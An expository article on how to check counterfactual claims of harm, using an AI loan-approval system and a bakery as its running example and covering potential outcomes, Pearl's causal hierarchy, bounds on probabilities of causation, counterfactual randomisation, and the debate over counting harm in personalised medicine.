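# Verifying claims about what would have happened without an AI's action

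## What a claim about harm compares

A claim that an action harmed someone usually compares what happened with what would have happened after a different action. Suppose an AI system that decides on business loans for a bank refuses to renew a bakery's loan, and the bakery closes within a year. Whether the refusal harmed the owner depends on whether the bakery would have stayed open with the loan. If it would have closed anyway, the refusal did not cause her to lose the business.

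The year in which the bank renewed never happened, so a statement about it is a *counterfactual claim*, a claim about the outcome a case would have had under an action that nobody took. Courts and doctors have long had to deal with such claims. Checking them also matters for AI, because some safety proposals would have developers prove, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that a system causes no harm compared with a baseline. Such a proof depends on the same comparison with events that never occur.

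### Two outcomes, one of them missing

A little vocabulary makes the comparison exact. The bakery in that year is the *case*, and the refusal is the *action*. The *baseline action* is the one with which the claim compares the refusal: here, renewal for the same sum at the same rate. The case has a *potential outcome* for each action. Y(refuse) is how the bakery stands a year after a refusal, and Y(renew) is how it stands a year after a renewal, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. The effect of the refusal on this bakery is

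Y(refuse) − Y(renew).

*Single-case harm* means that this difference is negative. Since the bakery closed, Y(refuse) is 0, so the only dispute is whether Y(renew) is 1. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the notation to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, who introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin, who extended them to non-experimental data in 1974.

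The baseline is part of the claim. The statistician Paul Holland stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. The same refusal may have a different effect when compared with renewal at half the sum, or with referral to a human loan officer. Which of these effects the bank ought to answer for is a moral or legal question, separate from whether a claim about a named baseline is true. The baseline also has to be specific. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment, and "renewal" is nearly as ill-defined if it covers both a one-month extension and a five-year one.

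Even when a claim names everything it compares, nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same case, and so nobody can observe the effect of an action on it. Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody can observe the test score she would have had after a year of the old programme. Flicking a light switch lets someone see the room both ways, but at different moments, so it shows the switch's effect only if the lamp would otherwise have behaved the same at both. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, flicking the switch would prove little.

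Holland described two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that two cases are alike, and compare this year's bakery with the same bakery last year, if the bank renewed its loan then, or with a similar bakery across town that got its renewal. Or a statistician can estimate the *average effect*, the difference between the average outcomes of a whole group under the two actions, from some businesses that got the loan and others that did not. Both methods need assumptions that usually can't be tested. For example, flour may have been cheaper last year, or the other bakery may have a more lenient landlord. Assigning loans at random makes the two groups comparable and removes much of this worry for the average, but Holland warned that where effects vary a lot from case to case, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular case.

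### Three questions about the same loan

A regulator looking into the bank could ask whether businesses close more often after a refusal than after a renewal, which she can answer from the bank's records. She could also ask what share of businesses like the bakery would close if the bank refused them all, and what share would close if it renewed them all. Here the records can give her the wrong answer, because the bank tends to refuse firms that already look weak, and weak firms close more often whatever the bank does. Or she could ask, as the owner does, whether this bakery, which was refused and then closed, would have stayed open with the loan.

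The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places such questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Other writers call the levels seeing, doing and imagining, and refer to the whole scheme as Pearl's causal hierarchy. Someone who can answer questions on one level can also answer those on lower levels, but not necessarily those on higher levels. Records of past prices do not show what doubling the price would do, and a drug trial does not show how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it, because nobody can repeat the trial on the same people in the same state. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels by time, with questions about interventions typically concerning future outcomes and counterfactual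 questions concerning events that have already happened.

A bet shows how much the effects at those two levels can differ. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. As Wang and colleagues point out, a policy of calling heads rather than tails has zero effect, because either call wins half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, the effect of that call was $10,000, because calling tails would have won.

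*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented population of patients to give numbers for all three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and nearly all of them do. Physicians mostly prescribe a drug to those who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and is fatal to everyone else.

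| Question | Answer in the invented population |
|---|---|
| What share survived, with and without the drug, as prescribed? | 74% with, 32% without |
| What share would survive if everyone took it, or if nobody did? | 25% if everyone, 40% if nobody |
| Of those who went without and died, what share would the drug have saved? | about 2% |

The drug looks good in the first row and bad in the second, even though both rows come from the same patients, because physicians tended to give the drug to people who would do well on it. The third row is the one that matters to a bereaved family, and it corresponds to the bakery owner's question, with the withheld drug in place of the withheld loan. A family that blamed a death on the missing prescription would be right about one time in fifty, a figure that neither of the other rows gives. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no conceivable experiment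 could sample this figure directly, because it concerns people who have already died untreated. They also prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers on higher levels undetermined. They could fill in the third row only because they had specified the population's mechanisms themselves.

### Computing the missing outcome

Such a set of mechanisms is a *structural causal model*. It has one equation for each variable it explains, which gives that variable's value in terms of other variables and unobserved background factors. It also has a probability distribution over the background factors, which stand for everything about a case that comes from outside the model. Each equation runs in one direction, from causes on the right to an effect on the left.

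A toy model of the bakery needs three of them, in units of £10,000:

- trade = a
- loan = trade + b
- cash = trade + loan + c

Trade is the year's surplus from selling bread, and *a* is whatever determines it, such as local demand. The bank lends in line with trade, adjusted by its lending policy, *b*. Cash at the end of the year depends on trade, the loan, and *c*, which covers all other gains and losses, such as a rent rise or a broken oven. The bakery closes if cash falls below zero. The figures are made up, but the equations have the same form as those in a worked example from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022).

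Suppose trade came to 1, the bank lent nothing, and the year ended with cash at −3, a shortfall of £30,000. Would the bakery have survived if the bank had renewed a £20,000 loan? Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

1. *Abduction* infers the background factors from what happened. Trade of 1 means that *a* was 1. A loan of 0 on trade of 1 means that *b* was −1. Cash of −3 means that *c* was −4.
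2. *Action* strikes out the equation for the loan and writes "loan = 2" in its place. The other equations stay.
3. *Prediction* solves the altered equations with the same background factors. Trade is still 1, since the loan is not among its causes. Cash is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1.

On this model the bakery closes anyway, £10,000 short, and the refusal was not what shut it.

Usually the facts fix the background factors less tightly, so the answer is a probability. Suppose an investigator has no accounts for the end of the year and knows only that trade was 1, that the bank refused to renew the loan, and that the bakery closed. She can infer only that *c* was below −1. The loan would have saved the bakery if *c* was at least −3. If the model's distribution implies that *c* is at least −3 in 40% of the cases where it is below −1, the probability that renewal would have kept this bakery open is 0.4. Courts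 use probabilities of this kind, though seldom so openly. Pearl describes the "but for" test of civil law as whether the injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided without the defendant's action. A probability of 0.4 does not meet that standard, so the owner would lose her case.

All of this depends on having the right equations, and the facts of the case may not show which equations are right. Suppose that credit does more for the bakery than the toy model allows, because a loan lets the owner service the oven and each pound lent also prevents a pound of losses. The last equation becomes cash = trade + 2 × loan + c. Because the actual loan was zero, the change does not affect the actual year, and abduction still gives *c* = −4. But with a loan of 2, cash is now 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, and the bakery stays open. Both models fit the bakery's accounts perfectly, but they give different answers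 about whether the bank ruined the owner.

### What to hold fixed

The second step of the procedure also contains a choice that is easy to miss. With trade at 1 and *b* at −1, the bank's own lending rule yields no loan. Imagining a renewal therefore contradicts the model, and something has to give way. Pearl's procedure gives up the lending rule for this one occasion, as if somebody had reached in and set the loan by hand, and it holds every background factor fixed. The alternative is to hold the rule fixed and let the background factors differ, reasoning back from the renewal to whatever would have led the bank to grant it. Philosophers call that *backtracking*, and it can reverse the verdict on the bakery (with the original three equations, and *c* at −4 throughout):

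| How the renewal comes about | Trade | Loan | Cash | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sets the loan; background factors stay as they were | 1 | 2 | −1 | closes |
| The bank follows its rule because trade was better | 3 | 2 | 1 | stays open |
| Trade was somewhat better and the bank's policy somewhat looser | 2 | 2 | 0 | just stays open |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues get the same kind of spread in their example. Intervening gives a single answer, 3, while backtracking gives 3, 4 or 3.5, depending on which background factors change.

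Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context. A loan officer who says the bakery would have been fine if the bank had renewed its loan, because the bank only renews when trade is strong, may be right without admitting fault. Philosophers who follow David Lewis mostly favor the intervention reading, in which a small miracle brings about the changed event and leaves the past alone. But Lewis evaluated counterfactuals at the possible worlds closest to the actual one, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that models in that style allow backtracking when they pick out the closest world. In a causal model, only what lies downstream of the changed variable can change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the two readings as suited to different tasks, and backtracking helps with diagnosis, for example.

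For claims about harm, intervention is the better rule. Backtracking would blame the refusal for the bakery's weak trade, which came first and which the bank did not cause. But even with intervention, someone still has to decide what counts as background. The loss in the coin bet is $10,000 only if the coin's landing is held fixed. If the coin were tossed again after the imagined call of tails, that call would win only half the time, and the expected loss from having called heads would drop to $5,000. The bakery's counterpart to the coin is *c*, the losses that supposedly would have come whatever the bank did. A rent rise that the landlord had announced in the spring belongs in *c*. If a flour supplier stopped the bakery's credit after hearing of the refusal, that loss is an effect of the refusal, and including it in *c* would leave out harm that the bank's decision caused.

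## What data can show about a single case

Somebody had to choose the toy model's equations before we could calculate a 40% chance that renewal would have saved the bakery. A real investigator starts from data, such as the bank's records or, with luck, a randomised trial. She needs a computable definition of harm before asking whether data can settle what happened to one bakery.

### A formula for harm

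Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned what they describe as the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a specific default, the baseline action. For a medicine the baseline may be a placebo, and for a doctor's negligent decision it may be standard clinical practice. The harm that action a caused, given circumstances x and outcome y, is then

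h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = z | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, z) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the baseline action, M is a structural causal model, and U is utility, a measure of how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome z that the baseline might have produced. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off under z, or zero if she would have been no better off, multiplied by the probability of z given what actually happened. That probability comes from abduction, action and prediction, so computing the formula requires a model.

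If an open bakery has utility 1 and a closed one has utility 0, the harm in the toy case is 0.4. The zero in the formula matters when the baseline could have turned out better or worse than what happened. Suppose the bakery ended the year with £10,000, and after a renewal it would have been equally likely to have £30,000 or a debt of £10,000. The expected difference is zero, but the harm is £10,000, because there was a 50% chance of a £20,000 shortfall. The *benefit*, which Richens and colleagues define the same way with the signs reversed, is also £10,000.

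Someone who has yet to act can average harm and benefit over the outcomes that the action may have. Richens and colleagues prove that these averages obey a simple equation:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm

A trial estimates the left-hand side. Many different pairs of benefit and harm have the same difference, and the trial does not separate them.

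Their own example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A trial of either treatment would show recovery rising from 50% to 80%. But treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is zero, while half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. An AI system would share the preference if it maximised utility minus λ times harm, where λ is its aversion to harm. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. (Whether an unobservable quantity should guide decisions at all is disputed.)

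The word "kills" makes the problem look easier than it is, because it already describes a mechanism. Someone who had only the trial results could not tell which of the two treatments had produced them. Richens and colleagues assume for their main results that the agent knows the causal model. In an appendix, they consider an unknown model and can give only upper bounds on the harm.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define harm differently in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Their definition depends on whether the action *caused* a bad outcome, in a wider sense of "caused" than "the outcome would not have happened otherwise". Suppose the bank calls in the bakery's loan, and a second lender would have done the same a day later. The bakery would have closed anyway, so there is no harm when the outcome is compared with the baseline. On their definition the bank did harm the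 owner, because the test for causation lets one hold fixed the fact that the second lender never acted. They also require the outcome to fall below a default level of utility, so a bank that considers giving the bakery £50,000 and decides against it has harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by choosing a suitable default action and using a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths. Both definitions take the causal model as given, so the difference between them is smaller for an investigator than it may seem.

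### One trial, two models

Suppose the bank lets a lottery decide which of a very large number of bakeries get their loans renewed. A year later, 60% of the renewed bakeries are open and 50% of the refused ones. Every bakery belongs to one of four types, according to what it would do after each decision, and here are two ways of dividing them up:

| Type of bakery | If renewed | If refused | Model A | Model B |
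|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the loan | open | closed | 10% | 50% |
| Ruined by the loan | closed | open | 0% | 40% |
| Survives either way | open | open | 50% | 10% |
| Closes either way | closed | closed | 40% | 0% |

A loan can ruin a bakery if, for example, the owner spends it on a second shop that never makes a profit, when a refusal would have led her to cut costs and barely survive. Under model A, refusal harms one bakery in ten and helps none, while under model B it harms five in ten and saves four in ten.

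Both models imply that 60% of bakeries survive with a loan and 50% survive without one, so no trial of this design can distinguish the models, however many bakeries take part. The trial shows only one of each bakery's two possible outcomes, and a bakery's type depends on both. The models also give different answers about the owner's case. Of every 50 bakeries that close after a refusal, a loan would have saved 10 under model A and all 50 under model B.

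The bakeries are an instance of the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved for Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches all the lower-level probabilities of the model generating the data also matches all its higher-level ones. Lower-level data would then be enough to answer any higher-level question. The theorem states that the models for which this happens have measure zero among all structural causal models. Roughly, a model picked at random is as unlikely to be one of them as a dart thrown at a square is to land exactly on the diagonal.

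In extreme cases, a trial can settle what would have happened in a single case. If every refused bakery in the lottery had stayed open, the trial would have shown that refusal closed none of them. Such cases may be more common in life than "measure zero" suggests, because real mechanisms are not chosen at random. For example, a firm that owes fifty times what it owns will close whatever the bank does. But when both outcomes are possible after either action, as with the bakeries, the trial alone does not settle what would have happened in a single case.

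More capable software does not close this gap either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies causal models whose equations are neural networks. It proves that such networks can reproduce all three levels of any structural causal model with finitely many observed variables and values, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies to them. A network trained until it matches the lottery perfectly may end up as model A or model B, and its fit to the data does not show which.

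### Deriving the bounds

The trial does rule out some answers. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how much a trial can rule out, and for the lottery the argument uses only addition. N is the percentage of bakeries that need the loan to survive, R is the percentage that the loan would ruin, S is the percentage that survive either way, and C is the percentage that close either way.

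- Renewed bakeries stay open if they are of type N or S, so N + S = 60.
- Refused bakeries stay open if they are of type R or S, so R + S = 50.
- Refused bakeries close if they are of type N or C, so N + C = 50.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives N − R = 10. Since R cannot be negative, N is at least 10. The third line caps N at 50, because C cannot be negative either. So refusal harmed between 10% and 50% of the bakeries. In general, if p is the survival rate after renewal and q the survival rate after refusal,

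max{0, p − q} ≤ share harmed by refusal ≤ min{p, 1 − q}.

The lottery took no account of type, so refused bakeries include the same share of type N as the whole population. Of every 100 refused bakeries, 50 closed, and between 10 and 50 of those were type N, which a loan would have saved. For an owner whose bakery was refused and then closed, the probability that renewal would have saved it is therefore between 20% and 100%.

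Tian and Pearl call the share harmed the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, and they call the owner's figure the *probability of necessity*. A third quantity, the *probability of sufficiency*, is the chance that a refusal would have closed a bakery that got its loan and thrived. Here it lies between 10 in 60 and 50 in 60, or about 17% and 83%.

Tian and Pearl prove that their bounds are sharp, which means they can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Models A and B show why in this case, since they lie exactly at opposite ends of the range. A larger trial would estimate the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but the gap between the ends would remain.

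Wide bounds can still rule out some claims. An expert witness or a simulator that put the share of bakeries harmed by refusals at 5% or 70% would be wrong. Bounds can sometimes also decide a case. If a court asks whether the bakery would more likely than not have survived, a range from 20% to 100% doesn't settle the question, but a higher lower end could. The lower end is 1 minus the ratio of the two closure rates, here 1 − 40/50. If only 20% of renewed bakeries had closed, against 50% of refused ones, it would be 60% and the owner would win, whichever model was true. With evidence from a trial alone, the owner can therefore win only if refusal more than doubles the closure rate.

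### What narrows them

The quickest way to get a single number is to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that renewal never ruins a bakery. Then R is zero, N is exactly 10, and the owner's probability is exactly 20%. Tian and Pearl show that this figure is still a valid lower bound without the assumption. A defendant who assumes monotonicity is therefore choosing the end of the range most favorable to him.

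Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If renewal harms nobody, then in every group of bakeries that one cares to pick out, at least as many must survive with the loan as without. Suppose half of the bakeries in the lottery are on high streets and half in villages, and the results look like this:

| | Open if renewed | Open if refused | Share harmed by refusal | Chance that a loan would have saved a refused bakery that closed |
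|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 90% | 50% | 40% to 50% | 80% to 100% |
| Village | 30% | 50% | 0% to 30% | 0% to 60% |
| All | 60% | 50% | 20% to 40% | 40% to 80% |

In the villages, the loan reduced survival by 20 points. It must therefore have ruined at least a fifth of the bakeries there, so monotonicity is false. This could not be seen in the overall figures of 60% and 50%. If the loan had helped in both places, the test would not have ruled out monotonicity, but monotonicity might still have been false, as it is in model B.

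The table also shows how *covariates*, known characteristics of each case, can narrow the bounds. Working out the range for each group and then averaging narrows the share harmed from 10%–50% to 20%–40%. An owner on the high street now has a strong case, but for an owner in a village, the range of 0% to 60% still includes both verdicts. Mueller (2021), in a thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed methods for narrowing the bounds in this way by combining covariates with a causal model. The simple version above needs little beyond the lottery, except that the decision must not affect the characteristic. A bakery's address qualifies, but its credit with the flour supplier at the end of the year does not. More detail seldom removes all the uncertainty, because the range for a group shrinks to a point only when one of the two outcomes is certain for everybody in it.

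Adding ordinary records to a trial can help more, which is surprising given how misleading such records are on their own. Suppose the bank had earlier made its own decisions about a hundred bakeries from the same population:

- It renewed 50 loans, and 45 of those bakeries stayed open.
- It refused 50 loans. Of those bakeries 10 stayed open and 40 closed.

According to the lottery, 60 of the hundred bakeries would have stayed open if the bank had renewed every loan. The bank renewed 45 of these, so the other 15 must be among the 50 it refused. At most 10 of those 15 can be bakeries that stayed open without the loan, so at least 5 closed. Renewal would therefore have prevented between 5 and 15 of the 40 closures, and the probability that it would have kept any one of these bakeries open is between 12.5% and 37.5%. The same calculation for all hundred bakeries gives a range of 10% to 25% for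 the share that refusal would harm.

The owners' range has shifted as well as narrowed because it concerns different bakeries. The lottery refused strong and weak firms alike, whereas the bank mostly refused weak ones, many of which would have failed even with a loan. An owner turned down by the bank rather than by a lottery needs this second figure, and she would lose her case with it, which a trial alone would not have shown.

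This method assumes that the lottery and the records cover the same kind of bakery, and that a loan has the same effect whether a banker or a lottery grants it. In the records, 45% of the bakeries were renewed and stayed open, and 5% closed despite a loan, so the survival rate with everyone renewed must lie between 45% and 95%. A lottery result of 40% would therefore contradict the assumptions. *Deriving Bounds and Inequality Constraints Using Logical Relations Among Counterfactuals* (2020) uses this kind of reasoning both to bound quantities that the data do not fix and to find inequalities that the data must satisfy if a causal model is right.

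Collecting records does not always narrow the bounds. If the bank had refused loans without regard to a firm's prospects, its records would match the lottery's 60% and 50%, and the bounds would not change. *Probabilities of Causation* (Li and Pearl, 2022) examines when such data improve on a trial alone. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a general method for problems with many variables. The investigator draws a *causal diagram*, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and supplies whatever trial data and records she has. The method searches all the models that fit both the diagram and the data, and finds the lowest and highest answers among them. The exact calculation usually requires too much computation, so the method approximates it by random sampling. The bounds are only as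 reliable as the diagram, because leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable does not directly affect another.

### Sampling a counterfactual

Experiments can sample some quantities on the third level, although researchers generally believed for a long time that this was impossible. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out which counterfactual quantities an experimenter can sample directly, with no model of the mechanisms. They call these quantities *realisable*.

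Their main tool is *counterfactual randomisation*, which extends a procedure that Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. At the bank it would go like this:

1. Pick a bakery at random from those that have applied.
2. Let the bank's system reach its decision as usual, and write the decision down before anybody acts on it.
3. Draw lots to determine what the bank actually does.
4. A year later, record whether the bakery is open.

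An ordinary randomised trial leaves out step 2. The lottery replaces the bank's decision, and nobody learns what the bank would have done. With step 2, an analyst can pick out the bakeries that the bank meant to refuse but the lottery renewed, and count how many stayed open. In a population like the hundred bakeries above, about 30% of them (15 in 50) would stay open. This share is a third-level quantity, because it combines a refusal with the outcome of a renewal. Economists call the comparison built on it the *effect of the treatment on the treated*. Step 2 is easy for software that writes its decision to a file, but a human loan officer might decide less carefully if she knew a lottery could overrule her.

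An experiment still can't show whether the closed bakery would have stayed open if the bank had granted the renewal. To sample that counterfactual, the experimenter would need to know that the bank meant to refuse the bakery, that the bakery closed after the refusal, and whether the same bakery stayed open after a renewal. The bakery would have to go through the year twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim rule this out by assuming that a case can go through any given causal process at most once. Even where someone can undo an action, as with an antidote to a drug, the patient may have changed in the meantime.

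They derive a test from that assumption. The test is to list everything that has to happen to produce each part of the quantity, then check whether any variable has to occur under two different sets of conditions. If one does, no experiment can sample the quantity; otherwise, an experimenter with enough control over the system can. Holland's fundamental problem, that nobody sees both potential outcomes of one case, follows as a special case.

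The test allows a claim to combine two *different* outcomes of the same case under conflicting conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that screens applications with two models, one for admission and one for scholarships. The college worries that a candidate who wins a place may miss out on money because of race. To check, it needs to know how often an applicant would be admitted if the application sent to the admission model indicated one race, and refused a scholarship if the application sent to the scholarship model indicated another. It can find out by sending the same CV to the two models under different names. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated by more than five percentage points. Nearly all of those trained with the counterfactual measure stayed within that limit. The simulated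 college is an easy case because an applicant's name is the only sign of race in its CVs. Real CVs mention schools and clubs, which can also indicate race.

The method has other limits, which Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge. The experimenter has to know the causal diagram, and in many settings she can't record a natural decision and then override it. A bank may also be unwilling to lend to firms that its own system has just turned down.

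Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, built an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and any collection of realisable data, and computes a counterfactual quantity whenever the two together determine it. They also proved that, whatever the diagram, realisable data never determine a quantity that lies beyond the reach of experiment, such as the probability that a refused and closed bakery would have survived. This result covers models with no restriction on the form of their equations, so stronger assumptions can still help. If we assume monotonicity, for example, we can calculate an exact figure for the owner.

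The new data do tighten bounds. For the owner's question, write r for the share of the bakeries marked for refusal that would survive with a loan, and k for the share of them that close after a refusal. Raghavan and Bareinboim's formula is

max{0, (r − (1 − k)) / k} ≤ probability that renewal would have saved the bakery ≤ min{1, r / k}.

With r at 30% and k at 80%, the formula for counterfactual randomisation gives 12.5% to 37.5%, the same range that the lottery and the old records gave. The ranges match because, when there are only two possible actions, the subtraction that found the 15 bakeries already yields r, so counterfactual randomisation adds nothing to the bounds. The trial-based formula that Raghavan and Bareinboim use for comparison omits this subtraction and would give 0% to 100% for the same hundred bakeries. In such cases, their comparison therefore overstates how much the new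 method improves the bounds.

The experiment adds information when there are three or more possible actions. If the bank can also renew at half the sum, subtraction gives only a combined total for the refused and half-renewed bakeries, but the experiment can separate them. One of the paper's simulations uses three actions, represented by three colours of car in front of an automated speed camera. With 10,000 artificial samples from each source, the range for a quantity like the owner's was clearly narrower with counterfactual data than with trial data, and both ranges contained the true value.

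Recording natural decisions also lets analysts test some assumptions previously taken on trust. An analyst who works from the bank's records often assumes that, among firms with equal trade, the bank's inclination to refuse doesn't help predict how a firm would do with a loan. After counterfactual randomisation, she can check this by taking firms with equal trade that the lottery renewed, and comparing those the bank had marked for refusal with those it had marked for renewal. If they survive at different rates, the assumption is false. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, sorts causal models by whether an experiment of this kind could refute their assumptions. Models with stronger assumptions can be used to answer more questions, but are harder to refute. Monotonicity is a claim about both outcomes of the same bakery, so no experiment can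 check it bakery by bakery, and analysts have to look for groups, like the village bakeries, in which it visibly fails.

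## Whether unobservable outcomes should guide decisions

Data can usually narrow the harm in a single case only to a range, and even a better experiment may not narrow it to one number. An AI system that maximised utility minus λ times harm would therefore base its actions partly on a quantity that nobody can measure. Statisticians have argued since at least 2000 about whether anyone should make decisions this way, mostly using examples of a doctor choosing a treatment.

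### The case for counting harm

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that a patient needs to know more than a drug's average effect. In their simplest example, 10% of the patients in a trial die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A health ministry might not care which, but Mueller and Pearl think that patients would. Suppose the drug also relieves pain temporarily. If it has no other effect, anyone in pain would want it. If it kills some people and saves others, patients with mild pain might refuse it, while those in agony might take it and hope to be among the people it saves.

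Their main example, also invented, is a trial in which 49% of patients survive a deadly disease with a drug and 21% survive without it. The figures are the same for men and women. A survey then looks at patients who were free to choose, and finds that 70% of each sex took the drug:

| Of every 100 patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 70 took the drug | 49 survived | 19 survived |
| 30 avoided it | 21 survived | 21 survived |

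The subtraction used on the bank's records also works here. According to the trial, 49 of 100 men would survive if they all took the drug. The survivors among the men who chose it already account for all 49, so none of the 30 who avoided it would have survived on it. But 21 of those 30 did survive, so the drug would have killed them. The trial also implies that 21 of 100 men would survive if nobody took the drug, and the survivors among the avoiders account for all of these. So the 49 survivors who took the drug would all have died without it, which means the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

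For women, the same reasoning shows that all 30 avoiders would have survived on the drug, and that none of the 70 takers would have survived without it. The drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, whereas a man has a real decision to make. They add that if doctors could find a marker for the men whom the drug kills, and withheld the drug from them, 70% of men would survive. They chose the numbers so that each range would narrow to a single value, which real data seldom allow.

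### Deciding without the missing outcome

Philip Dawid, a Cambridge statistician, argued in 2000 that causal inference does not need potential outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) apply that view to Mueller and Pearl's proposal, calling it "dangerously misguided".

Dawid and Senn start from the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same patient. From the trial's rates of 49% and 21% alone, a doctor can therefore infer only that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of patients and kills between 0% and 21%. Narrowing either range to a single figure requires further conditions, which Dawid and Senn say will almost never hold in practice.

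Dawid and Senn then argue that the doctor can decide without the figure. She needs only the probability that this patient will recover with the drug and the probability that he will recover without it, given what she knows about him. A trial can supply both, and she should treat him if he is more likely to recover with the drug. If she does this for every patient, more of them will recover than under any other rule that uses the same information. If the drug is scarce, she should start with the patients whose chances it improves most. A rule that counts harm separately therefore leads to fewer recoveries whenever it leads to a different choice, which Dawid and Senn find hard to call ethical.

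Estimating the missing outcome anyway would not help her decide. Dawid and Senn compare this to a case where a study recorded whether its patients had a certain gene, but the doctor doesn't know whether her own patient has it. She could work out his chances of recovery with and without the gene, then average the two, weighted by how common the gene is. This would only give her back the overall recovery rate. The patient's pair of potential outcomes is another characteristic she doesn't know, so averaging over it gives the same result.

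Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist. They think it makes no sense to talk about *the* outcome a patient would have had unless the present state of the universe fixes its whole future, and even then nobody has the information to work it out. The rest of their argument does not depend on this doubt. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid in which counterfactuals have meaning without universal determinism. Someone could accept this compromise and still choose treatments exactly as Dawid and Senn recommend.

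Their reasoning is hard to fault for a doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible. It also shows how odd the patients in the painkiller example are. A patient's chance of dying is 10% with or without the drug, whichever story about it is true, so someone who cares only about her own survival and comfort should take it in both cases. Mueller and Pearl add that a patient may trust the drug because a relative took it and recovered, but an ordinary decision analysis can include that as evidence about the patient's own chances. Which story is true could still matter to a patient who minds *being killed by the drug* more than she minds dying of the disease. Dawid and Senn's proof does not address her, because it counts only recoveries.

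It also doesn't address the bakery owner's case. A court deciding whether the bank caused her to lose the business wants to know what would have happened otherwise. The court has no treatment to choose, and recovery rates for future cases are no substitute for that knowledge.

### Asking the patients first

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of "harm". *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a patient does worse on one treatment than that same patient would have done on the other. *Interventionist harm* occurs when a doctor chooses a treatment with a worse expected result, based on the relevant facts she has about the patient. They think interventionist harm is closer to how medicine works. Doctors often prescribe a new treatment because trials found it no worse on average than the old one. Some patients may do worse on it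 than they would have on the old treatment, but the doctor has still met the standard of care.

In a published commentary, Mueller and Pearl objected that good decisions need counterfactuals, because only a counterfactual analysis had revealed the danger to men in their drug example. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers use to get results about real quantities.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the comparison was unfair, because Mueller and Pearl had used the survey in the counterfactual analysis and left it out of the other one. The survey shows which treatment each patient *intended* to have. Combining it with the trial gives survival rates for men of each intention:

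| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug (70%) | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it (30%) | 0% | 70% |

Among the men who would avoid the drug, it lowers survival by 70 percentage points. These men make up 30% of all men, and 30% of 70 is 21, which matches Mueller and Pearl's figure for the share of men killed. This calculation doesn't involve two outcomes of the same man. The doctor can also act on it by asking each man whether he would choose the drug and giving it only to those who say yes. Then 70% of the men survive, as many as Mueller and Pearl hoped to save with a marker.

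Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement always holds for one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome, and a trial and survey that an analyst can properly combine. The analyst can infer some counterfactual harm from the data exactly when the analyst can also infer that treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make the same decisions "in uncontroversial settings".

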